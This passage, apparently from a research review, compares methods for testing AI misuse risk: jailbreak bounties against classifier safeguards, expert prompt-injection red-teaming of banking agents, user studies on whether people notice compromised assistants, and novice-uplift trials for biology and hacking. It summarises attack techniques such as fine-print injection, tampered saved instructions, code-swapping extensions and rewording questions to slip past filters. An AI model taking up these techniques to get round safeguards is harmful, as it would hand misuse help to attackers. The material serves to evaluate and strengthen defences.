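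Many of the best-scoring reports also exploited the grading more than the filters. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or obtained long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms. The team read some of these answers and judged them much less useful than their scores implied. This weakness in the bounty made the safeguard look worse than it was, but participants also spent part of those 4,720 hours attacking the scoring system instead of the safeguard.

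The largest limitation is that the version the bounty participants attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell an assistant like that. The paper's better-known figure, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals, belongs to a later version that guarded only against chemical weapons. The team tested that version with automated attacks, not with bounty participants. The 4,720 hours and the 0.38 points therefore don't show that one system was both robust and practical.

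### What the successor changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing a system that a company could use. It began with filters of the older design, tuned to refuse very little. After an average of 27 self-reported hours, bounty participants found four jailbreaks that got answers to all eight of the new programme's questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The earlier version's clean record evidently depended at least partly on how readily it refused.

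The new design judges each answer together with the request that led to it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. A check based on the model's own internal activity, which takes very little compute, runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a more capable filter. The final version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at half detail.

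The team's main measure was the number of these vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which fell from 0.019 for the older design to 0.005 for the final one. But these rates are based on 13 findings for the older design and only one for the final design. If the final design had been as weak as the older one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but the bounty provides only modest statistical evidence for it.

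The rules of the bounty also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid more than before for attacks that worked on every question, but less for narrower ones. It added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail, because the earlier scheme had given participants no reason to go beyond half. It also gave participants sample questions with their grading checklists, and half of the target questions were new. These changes were sensible, but they make the systems harder to compare. Better rewards and feedback should lead to more discoveries, while lower payments for partial successes might discourage people from reporting attacks that would have counted as high-risk.

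According to a footnote, no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the second-to-last system, meaning a single jailbreak that produced fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a winner is therefore weak evidence that a system can resist the most capable attackers, who may not have entered.

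### Hired experts

Hiring experts gives a firm more control over who attacks and what they work on. For *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) recruited seven experienced red teamers through a specialist company. The red teamers worked a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. The researchers paid them for their time instead of offering a prize.

The experts tested an unusual defence against prompt injection. The defence turns any untrusted text into a picture before the model reads it. Current models can read text in a picture but are less likely to follow instructions in it. The experts attacked four models in 42 simulated banking cases, each of which combined a user's task with a harmful goal. They could choose whether the model received their attack as text or as a picture, and they saw its reply and the details of every tool call. Of the 2,894 attacks they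 submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, either as text or as a picture.

Zhang and colleagues then reused those 386 attacks across the models and cases, and counted a case as broken if any of them succeeded.

| Model | Cases broken with attacks as text (of 42) | Cases broken with attacks as pictures (of 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 7 |
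| Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 | 5 |

The defence worked very well for Haiku, but it protected only one extra case out of 42 for each of the two strongest models. However, the researchers had told Haiku to act without asking for clarification, because no attack in their reported trials had succeeded under its default instructions. A firm whose assistant checks with the user before making an unclear payment might see far less benefit from the defence.

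Pooling the attacks in this way makes good use of a small team, since an idea that one person develops against one model is also tried against all the others. It doesn't produce a success rate in the ordinary sense, because the 386 attacks were already known to work somewhere and each case gave the attacker hundreds of chances.

Small teams also have little time for each test. Four models, 42 cases and two forms of delivery make 336 combinations, which left about 26 minutes of expert time for each. Seven people from one company may share habits and favourite techniques. The researchers collected no data on the experts' backgrounds or behaviour, so their study can't show which kinds of experience mattered. A firm that repeats the exercise could recruit from two companies and compare what each group finds.

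The payments in the four studies compare as follows:

| Study | Prizes or fees | Per person | Per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | $40,000 | $86 | 15 cents per attempt |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | $171,800 | About $86 | About 10 cents per attempt |
| Sharma and colleagues | $95,000 | About $520 per active participant | $13–$29 per estimated hour |
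| Zhang and colleagues | About $20,000 | About $2,900 | About $139 per hour |

The very low cost figures for the competitions exclude building the platform, running the models and handling appeals. A firm that already has a test copy of its assistant can have experts working on it within days. To run a public contest, it would also have to build the scenarios, write rules that contestants can't easily exploit, and accept that strangers will learn how its product fails.

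### Deciding what to reward

People look for the easiest way to earn the reward, which may not be what the organiser wanted to measure. The 2025 contest had prizes for the total number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Paying for totals encourages people to reuse a working attack wherever it fits. This helps if the firm wants to know how widely one attack can spread, but it fills the data with near-copies of the same attack. Paying for the first success in each scenario encourages people to try scenarios that nobody has broken yet, and produces a better list of things to fix.

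A firm testing its email assistant could pay participants for the first success in each scenario and add a large bonus for any message that works in several. It should not use the results to estimate how long fraudsters would persist, because participants competing for prizes stop when another prize seems unlikely. Hourly pay would not solve this, since it gives participants little reason to stop.

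### Feedback and time

How much feedback participants should get depends on the threat model. A test of the invoice fraud should show participants only what an outsider would learn, such as whether a reply arrives. If the fraudster could practise on a private copy, participants should see everything. When the firm doesn't know which case is more realistic, it can assign participants to the two conditions at random. The difference between the two groups' success rates would show how much protection secrecy provides.

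Detailed feedback helps red teamers find weaknesses faster, so Cunningham and colleagues recommend giving them sample questions and checklists. A real novice asking about weapons would have no checklist, so feedback about correctness gives participants an advantage even over an attacker who can see every reply.

A short time limit can exclude the most serious attacks from a study. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack a small Italian language model, and collected 1,364 conversations, 185 of them successful. In Anthropic's later bounties, jailbreaks that got a system to answer every question took far longer, an average of 27 hours on one system and 100 hours on another.

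The total number of hours can hide this problem. The experts in Zhang and colleagues' study worked 144 hours in total, or about 20 hours each, which was enough to develop and refine an idea. If 144 people had worked an hour each, the total would have been the same, but none of them could have found an attack that takes a day to develop. Reports should state how long individuals worked as well as the total.

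### Choosing targets

People who can switch targets tend to leave the difficult ones, especially when every success helps them win. In the 2026 competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000. Hiding the models' names couldn't prevent this, because participants soon learn which models are easier to attack. The unequal totals don't by themselves bias the success rate per attempt, and successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest. But the people who persist with a difficult model may be more skilled than those who leave, which would make the model look weaker than it is.

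Participants who can switch between models can also reuse a successful attack on the next one, so the order in which they attack the models can affect the results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already refined their attacks on other models.

To compare two suppliers fairly, a firm should assign participants to them at random, as Pfister and colleagues did with some of the defences in Gandalf, and give each person the same number of attempts. If it wants only to find weaknesses, it should let participants choose their targets. It can do both by starting with a stage in which targets are randomly assigned and then letting participants attack any target, as long as it reports the two stages separately.

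### A baseline of plain requests

Some forbidden requests succeed without any attack. Unless a study measures how often this happens, the red teamers' success rate will include failures that an ordinary user could have caused by asking. In 110 conversations, the students made the request with no special technique, and 7 (6.4%) succeeded, compared with 14.2% of the rest. Almost half of that 14.2% might therefore have had nothing to do with the students' techniques.

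This estimate is rough because seven successes in 110 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 13%, and because the students chose when to ask plainly and may have done so on easier tasks. Giarrusso and colleagues also found that one task, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48%. A better design would send a plain version of every request to every model many times before the red teamers start. For the email assistant, the equivalent is a message that openly asks it to change the bank details.

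Running the same attacks on a model without safeguards shows how many fail for other reasons, so that those failures aren't credited to the safeguards. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red teamers' prompts, only about 16% succeeded against a model with no refusal training. The rest probably failed because the participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the two filters. Ordinary refusal training reduced the success rate to about 14%, and the filters reduced it to 0.5%.

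## Testing whether users notice an attack

Red teamers can measure how often a planted message takes control of an email assistant, but not whether a worker who reads the assistant's summary would spot a false line about a supplier's bank details. Gray Swan's 2026 contest used a model to make that judgement, by scoring whether the agent's reply concealed the attack. A user study instead gives people a compromised assistant and records what they do with it.

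### Designing the study

People who know that a study is about security will look for attacks, so researchers have to hide its purpose. This is deception even if nobody lies, because participants agree to the tasks and the recording without knowing that the study includes an attack. Such a study therefore needs ethics review, and afterward the researchers should debrief participants on what they hid and why.

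*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), a platform for this kind of research. The study tested 303 people from Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants. Each person did three of nine jobs with the help of an AI agent. The jobs included choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, planning a trip and dealing with email, and every job contained an attack. In the email job, a message in the inbox told the agent to collect personal details from other messages, send them to the attacker and delete the evidence.

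The team had tested the attacks on the chosen model in advance, and the attacks worked in 98.9% of trial runs. Without this check, a participant who reports nothing unusual may have had an agent that resisted the attack.

A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on their tasks, and the platform logged their messages, their clicks and the agent's actions. In the questionnaires, participants reported whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's work and, if so, what it was. The next question, about how serious the manipulation was, revealed that it had happened. In a study with several tasks, that question has to come after the last task because it tells people what to look for.

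The secrecy wasn't perfect. Before starting, participants rated their confidence in spotting problems with AI systems, which may have made some of them more watchful. Every group also received some kind of warning about AI risks, so HAT-Lab can't show how often people notice an attack without one.

A firm could adapt the design by telling participants that it is trying out new office software and asking them to settle a dozen invoices before lunch. Participants need a goal other than spotting the attack, so that checking takes time away from finishing the work, as it does in a real office. The firm should log whether the false bank details appeared on the participant's screen, whether the participant opened the original invoice, and which account they paid.

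The interview afterwards should move from open questions to specific ones. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) told 29 people that they were taking part in a "simulated online shopping experiment" and secretly altered the shopping sites they used. Before the debriefing, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and then why there had been so many pop-ups and offers. Twenty-five participants thought these came from the sites, while four suspected the researchers. A firm should report how many participants guessed the purpose of its study and check whether excluding them changes the results.

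### Noticing an attack and understanding it

In the HAT-Lab group that saw only a static notice at the start, participants noticed something odd 8.6% of the time, counting answers of either "yes" or "unsure". They could also describe how the attack worked only 2.7% of the time.

Li and colleagues present these figures as percentages of participants, but their tables make sense only if the unit is a task. Across all the groups, participants noticed 14.1% of attacks, and 85 of the 303 (28%) noticed at least one. If everyone in a group had been equally likely to notice each attack, about 35% would have noticed at least one of their three. Some people were evidently more observant than others, so the analysis must allow for clustering by participant, as in a red-teaming contest.

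For a firm's purposes, the 2.7% figure is too strict, because a worker can phone the supplier to check without knowing what a prompt injection is. The 8.6% figure may be too generous, because it can include people who felt uneasy about something harmless. Every HAT-Lab task contained an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate for comparison. If 6% of participants would have answered "yes" or "unsure" without an attack, the attacks raised the rate by less than three percentage points. A firm should give some participants the same inbox without the injection, and count an attack as noticed only if the participant's doubts were about something the attacker had changed.

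How often users notice an attack also depends on what evidence it leaves. HAT-Lab's cover-letter attack made the agent write "Universität" instead of "University", which anyone who read the letter could see. In the travel task, the agent added $10 to a rival company's fare, and a participant would have had to look up the fare elsewhere to find out. An average over such different attacks is a poor guide to how often users would notice a false line in a summary.

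Sample size also limits what a study can show. If 9 out of 100 people notice an attack, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 16%. That range is narrow enough to show that most people miss the attack, but too wide to show which of two similar warnings works better.

### Experts and warnings

IT professionals in the static-notice group noticed 6.8% of attacks, compared with 9.6% for everyone else. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that professionals concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and don't question how it was done. They may be right, but a gap of 2.8 points could easily be due to chance in a group of 183 people. The difference by education was larger. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, and the others noticed 10.7%. People who were sure they could spot AI problems did about as well as those who weren't.

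Warnings had a clearer effect. A reminder attached to each of the agent's replies raised the rate of noticing to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the participant when the agent's output was suspicious raised it to 25%. With the alert, the share of attacks that participants could correctly describe rose from 2.7% to 17.2%. But the benefit differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Noticed with a static notice | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
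|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 9.8% | 50% |
| Writing cover letters | 6.3% | 40% |
| Handling email | 9.3% | 15% |
| Planning a trip | 7.9% | 15% |

Li and colleagues think the alert helped most where people could easily check the agent's work. People can see a misspelt word at a glance, but to check an email they have to find and read the original. The paper gives two incompatible sets of group sizes, and the overall results fit only the set in its tables, which puts 60 people in the alert group. Each figure in the last column is then based on about 20 people, and the 15% for email represents about three people. That is too few to conclude that alerts would help a firm's email users at all.

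The alert also had an unrealistic advantage, because there was always a real attack. In an office, most alerts would be false alarms, and workers might soon click through them. Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed the attacks often said that they trusted AI systems more after the study, especially if they had received the reminder or the alert. One IT professional said that the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety".

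### People compared with agents

If people are good at resisting the tricks that fool agents, having a person check an agent's work should stop many attacks. Two studies have compared people and agents on the same web pages.

Guo and colleagues studied *dark patterns*, which are designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend, such as a paid extra that is already ticked. They used a browser extension to insert these into 55 live websites. People avoided 67.5% of them, and five agents built on 2025 models avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. People and agents both did well against guilt-inducing messages and badly against hidden charges, which people discovered only 17.6% of the time. Participants said they often dismissed pop-ups by reflex without reading them.

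The near tie doesn't prove that people and agents are equally vulnerable. With only 29 human participants, the study could have missed substantial differences, and similar averages can result from different mistakes. People avoided 86% of pop-up advertisements, compared with 66% for agents that worked only from screenshots and at least 93% for agents that also received the page's underlying elements.

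In *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) altered 39 web tasks in six ways each to make 234 hostile pages. They gave the pages to six agents and divided them among 39 people. Their new attack, fine-print injection, hid malicious instructions in a long privacy policy. They counted the attack as successful against a person who accepted the policy and then entered sensitive information that the task didn't require.

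| Attack | Success against people | Success against agents |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the fine print | 89.7% | 17.9%–74.4% |
| Form asks for irrelevant private data | 74.4% | 7.7%–76.9% |
| Link to a phishing page | 38.5% | 0%–38.5% |
| Paid subscription switched on by default | 76.9% or 35.9% | 74.4%–100% |
| Emotional pressure to subscribe | 69.2% or 66.7% | 0%–2.6% |
| Link that freezes the page | 10.3% | 0%–17.9% |

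Where the table has two figures for people, the first comes from the paper's results table and the second from its text. The discrepancy makes little difference for emotional pressure, which hardly ever worked on agents. For the default subscription, however, people were either much better than agents at switching it off or only slightly better, depending on which figure is correct.

Among the agents, OpenAI's Operator had the lowest attack success rates, and much of its safety came from stopping or asking for confirmation. It finished between 26% and 51% of its tasks, depending on the attack, while the people finished all of theirs.

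The researchers had told participants to avoid privacy violations, which should have made them more careful than usual. But the private data belonged to a fictional person, so participants lost nothing by giving it away, and the instructions deliberately didn't specify which details to enter. A firm can give participants a reason to be careful by offering a bonus that they lose if they send money to the wrong account.

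In both studies, people did the tasks themselves instead of supervising an agent, so the figures don't measure how often a worker would catch a compromised assistant. But they suggest that a reviewer would add little protection against hidden charges or fine print, which people rarely examine.

### What people hand in

Two studies of programmers recorded what participants did as well as what they said. In *Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), 21 people, mostly graduate students with security training, completed two short coding tasks with ChatGPT. For eight of them, the researchers had changed the account's saved instructions so that ChatGPT wrote insecure code. For the other 13, a malicious browser extension replaced the code they copied from ChatGPT before they pasted it.

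Seven of the eight, and ten of the 13, submitted code with both planted weaknesses. Only two people reported anything strange. One submitted vulnerable code anyway, and the other submitted clean code but thought the odd text was left over from a previous participant.

Participants who submitted clean code weren't necessarily careful either, because the extension left ChatGPT's original code alone whenever a reply contained several pieces of code in the same language. The study also had no group with an untampered ChatGPT, so it can't show how many people would have submitted insecure code without an attack. The paper appeared in October 2026, but its sessions took place between November 2024 and May 2025, with a much weaker ChatGPT. Newer models may be harder to manipulate through saved instructions, but that wouldn't stop an extension that swaps the code after the model has replied.

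Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied where checking fails. Each of 36 programmers did six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in two it had a defect that they missed. These silent defects were planted mistakes rather than attacks, but they pose the same difficulty as a compromised assistant, because the work looks finished and nothing draws attention to the flaw.

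The researchers had usable results for 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of them, but they checked something relevant to the task's requirements in only 40. In 35, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, such as a wrong result from a test of their own. They recognised the problem in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71 (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

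Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This trend seems to contradict HAT-Lab's result for experts, but the defects here were in code that a good programmer could read and test. Expertise should help a worker detect an attack when the evidence is in the work. For example, an accountant may be good at spotting an implausible total but can't tell that an account number is false by looking at it.

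The study also shows how quickly participants become suspicious. After three tasks, participants saw their results, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement. Even so, a firm that attacks each participant several times should report the results of the first attack separately, because participants are unsuspecting only during that attack.

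The heightened caution may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, a study that puts an attack in every task will make people look more vigilant than they would be at work, where many accurate summaries may separate one attack from the next.

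Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably indicated whether a participant would catch a defect. A firm can learn more from a log of which documents people opened than from an eye tracker. Time spent on the task was also a better indicator. Participants took 10.8 minutes on average when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

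### Combining the two rates

A firm that knows how often injections compromise its assistant, and how often users notice, can estimate how many attacks get past both:

share unnoticed = P(compromise) × (1 − P(notice, given compromise))

If 2% of injections compromise the assistant and users notice 8.6% of those, about 1.8% of injections (0.02 × 0.914) succeed unnoticed. Out of 10,000 injections, 200 would compromise the assistant, and users would notice about 17 and miss about 183.

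Users notice attacks so rarely that they hardly affect the total. Raising the noticing rate to 25%, as HAT-Lab's alerts did, would reduce the unnoticed share only to 1.5%. Halving the rate at which injections compromise the assistant would reduce that share to 0.9%. On these figures, a firm should pay for better defences in the assistant before it pays to train staff to be suspicious.

The calculation is valid only if the 8.6% applies to the injections that succeed. HAT-Lab's attacks worked almost every time, and nobody knows whether they resemble the 2% that would get past a well-defended assistant. A filter that removes crude injections may leave the ones that are hardest for people to notice. The remaining injections could also be easier to notice, if an injection has to be blatant to work on the model.

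This dependence matters more when people notice more. Suppose that a much better warning raises the average rate of noticing to 50%, and that half of the injections are polished and half crude. The polished ones compromise the assistant 3.5% of the time and people notice 10% of them. The crude ones succeed 0.5% of the time and people notice 90%. The average compromise rate is still 2%, so multiplying the averages gives 1% unnoticed. The correct figure is 1.6%, because most of the successful injections are polished:

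(0.5 × 0.035 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.005 × 0.10) = 0.016

The firm can best avoid this error by running the two studies in sequence. Red teamers attack the assistant first, and the firm then shows users a random sample of the compromised outputs. The rate at which users notice attacks will then apply to the attacks that need a human to stop them, at least for attackers who resemble the red teamers.

Even an accurate estimate of how many attacks go unnoticed doesn't measure how much harm attacks cause. In HAT-Lab's email task, the attack made the agent send the personal details and then delete the evidence, so a user who became suspicious afterwards could investigate but couldn't recover the data. One programmer in the ChatGPT study noticed something odd and still handed in vulnerable code. An unnoticed attack can also fail, for example because the firm phones the supplier before paying. When deciding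 about the email assistant, the firm should therefore replace the rate of noticing with the share of compromised sessions in which participants stopped the payment, for whatever reason.

### When people decide what counts as an attack

For some attacks, whether people notice is part of the definition of success. Researchers who alter an image to fool a classifier usually want it to look normal to a person. They traditionally tried to ensure this by limiting how much any pixel could change:

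max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is the original value of a pixel, x′ᵢ is the altered value, and ε is a small limit. Newer attacks change an object's colours or redraw parts of the picture with an image generator. They don't stay within such a limit, so researchers have to ask people whether the result looks normal.

*SCOOTER* (2025) tested six supposedly unnoticeable image attacks with 346 participants and found that none of them were unnoticeable. It used an equivalence test, in which the researchers decide beforehand how large a difference can be before it matters. An attack passes only if the ratings rule out a larger difference. This is a stricter standard than failing to detect a difference, since a study with too few raters may miss even an obvious one.

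If people can notice that an image has been altered, a success rate that counts only the classifier's mistakes will overstate how well the attack works where a person also examines the image. The same image could still get past an automatic upload filter that nobody supervises. People rating pictures for signs of tampering are also much more attentive than people scrolling past them, so an alteration that raters notice may often go unnoticed in practice.

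Phishing pages usually have to fool both a detector and a person. In 2024, Yuan, Hao and colleagues reported two user studies with a total of 470 participants in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* They tested pages altered to evade a machine-learning detector, including real ones that had got past a detector in commercial use. Most of the altered pages deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. Whether people noticed an alteration depended more on its kind than its size. They were more likely to notice added typing errors, but tended to overlook a replaced background, which changes far more of the page.

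## Randomised trials of misuse by novices

Researchers can measure uplift with a randomised trial. They randomly assign novices to attempt a stand-in for a harmful task with or without AI, then compare how many in each group succeed.

Random assignment is important because people who choose to use AI may be more determined or better with computers than those who don't, and might do better even if the AI didn't help. With enough participants, random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, called *arms*, so any large difference in success is probably due to the AI.

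The trial task must require the same skills as the harmful task without being dangerous. Biologists can have novices grow a harmless virus instead of a deadly one. A firm testing its email assistant could ask novices to write fraudulent payment requests to the accounts department of an invented company. Accountants who don't know which arm each message came from could then judge whether they would have paid.

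### Why testing safeguards takes three arms

A firm might remove its AI assistant's safeguards for a trial and find that 30% of the novices who use the assistant write a convincing scam, compared with 10% of those without AI. The assistant's uplift would be 20 percentage points, but the trial would not test the safeguards, because no participant had to get past them.

If the firm leaves the safeguards on and only 14% succeed, it still can't tell how strong they are. Perhaps they blocked most of the help the assistant could have given, or perhaps the assistant is bad at writing scams. To separate these explanations, the firm has to run all three arms. If p₀ is the success rate without AI, p₁ the rate with the safeguarded assistant and p₂ the rate with the unsafeguarded one, then:

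- full uplift from the model = p₂ − p₀
- uplift that remains despite the safeguards = p₁ − p₀
- uplift that the safeguards prevent = p₂ − p₁

Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the AI system, 14% with the safeguarded system and 30% with the unsafeguarded system. The safeguards then prevent 16 of the 20 percentage points of uplift, or 80%. If the unsafeguarded rate (p₂) were also 14%, the safeguards would prevent none of the uplift, although the result in the safeguarded arm would look just as reassuring.

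A two-arm trial is enough for a firm that only wants to know whether its assistant, as sold today, helps beginners commit fraud. But the trial would not measure how much help they could get if somebody published a jailbreak.

### Three trials from 2026

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus and took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave beginners difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Most of the team worked at the AI data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive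 cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a hacking trial run at the research institute RAND and commissioned by the UK AI Security Institute. All three trials used leading models from 2025.

| Trial | People | Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Safeguards on the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing the core laboratory workflow | 6.6% | 5.2% | Safety classifiers off |
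| Zhang, Knight and colleagues | 57 | Accuracy on eight sets of biology problems | About 5% | Over 17% | On |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 | Novices completing the easiest of three attack chains | Not stated | 18 points higher | On; half of AI users met refusals |

Active Site's participants worked in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core workflow consisted of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three steps, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the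 success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

The group with AI did better on less demanding measures. More of its members grew cells successfully (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the team estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

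The trial doesn't show whether safety classifiers would have stopped the participants, because the models ran without classifiers. It also didn't fully test an unsafeguarded model, because a model trained to refuse can still do so with the classifiers off.

In the computer-based study, Zhang, Knight and colleagues state that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The control group's accuracy was 5%, which gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy with AI was about three and a half times the control group's. If the control group had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%. The uplift is still large, and the interval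 for the odds ratio (2.63 to 6.87) is far from 1. Novices with AI also beat the experts on three of the four problem sets that both attempted.

Only part of this study was a randomised trial. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The team randomly assigned each of the other 47, who could program, to one condition.

The same study used a language model to read what participants with AI had written about their work, and classed 89.6% as giving "no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards". The study reports this as 89.6% having little difficulty getting dangerous information despite the safeguards. The data don't support a claim that strong, because the figure would include anyone who never mentioned safeguards, even someone whose questions never triggered one. It is also unclear what was counted, since this percentage and others like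 it fit a denominator of 77, but the study had only 57 people. The study does show that participants still got a great deal of uplift on these problems with the safeguards in place. It can't show how much uplift the safeguards prevented, or whether the developers had meant to block such questions.

Participants in RAND's trial had eight hours to work through simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with more technical skill, but most of the trial's estimates of uplift were not statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step.

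Half of RAND's AI users had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. The refusals evidently slowed people down. The trial can't show whether they also stopped anyone from succeeding, because no group used the same models without safeguards.

RAND's result was out of date within weeks. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together for less than $20. The researchers' prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, and they intervened mainly when a process froze. Although this wasn't a trial with novices, it leaves little reason to think that novices would still fail the harder chains.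 The safeguards on these public models didn't stop the agent from solving the challenges.

### Why the results differ

The computer-based problems had answers that a model could supply as text. In the laboratory, participants also had to keep cells alive and recognise when they were unhealthy. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them. The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. In the DNA task, they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, so people with AI were no more likely to order the right materials, though they did order sooner.

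Results also depend on how a study defines success. Active Site counted as a failure any participant who did well at two of its core tasks but failed the third, while each problem in the computer-based study could add to a novice's score. Like Active Site, RAND counted completed chains, and its harder chains were so difficult that even useful help rarely led to success.

Uplift also depends on what the control group already has. In one set of problems, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave every participant the scientific paper that described the method they needed. The advantage of AI disappeared. Participants scored 0.534 on average with AI and 0.582 without it. Much of AI's contribution elsewhere may have been finding the right paper.

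For these reasons, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, advises against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory experiments. It recommends that studies separately measure how well people find information, plan, solve problems as they arise, carry out the physical work and recover from failure. Writing is most of the work in an email scam, so the computer-based study is probably the better guide for a firm worried about such scams.

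### Trials that vary the safeguards

Few trials compare novices who have only internet search, a model without safeguards, or a safeguarded model. Anthropic described one in its 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which apply to models that may need stronger protection against misuse for weapons. Twenty-four novices with scientific or technical backgrounds, but no experience in biology, spent up to 16 hours writing a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Each group had eight people, and the group with the safeguarded model also had a tool that applied a jailbreak developed by an expert red teamer. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans against a rubric.

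The group with the unsafeguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the safeguarded model and a jailbreak did about as well as the group with no AI. The model could therefore provide uplift, but novices using this jailbreak got little or none of it.

Because of technical problems at the start, the safeguarded group had three days instead of two. The extra day should have raised its scores, so it doesn't explain why they were low, although the technical problems may have lowered them. A greater concern is that each group had only eight people. The trial could easily have missed a moderate uplift, so the lack of a significant difference between the safeguarded and control groups doesn't prove that they performed equally well.

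A trial that gives participants a jailbreak measures how useful the model is to a novice who has obtained a working attack from an expert. It doesn't measure how many novices would find a jailbreak by themselves. A firm could test that by giving its safeguarded group no jailbreak, or by giving one to only part of the group. Anthropic attributed the poor results to the damage that the jailbreak did to the model's answers, and warned that other jailbreaks might do less damage. Zhu and colleagues later found that the strongest models lose little of their ability under the best attacks, so the same trial might turn out differently today.

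*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier three-arm trial in which Anthropic tested 30 people in 2024 with a safety-trained version of Claude 3, an unrestricted version, or neither. The trial found no significant uplift. If the unrestricted model gives people no measurable help, a trial can't show how well safeguards work, because there is no help for them to block. A firm should therefore run a small pilot to confirm that its unrestricted model improves performance before it pays for the third arm.

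Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial at Amazon, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The three groups differed in their access to AI but not in safeguards. One worked without AI, one worked with it, and one wrote a plan without AI on the first day and revised it with AI on the second. The researchers wanted to distinguish AI's help with creating a plan from its help with improving one. However, no group revised its plan without AI, so the second day's improvements may be partly due to the extra four hours.

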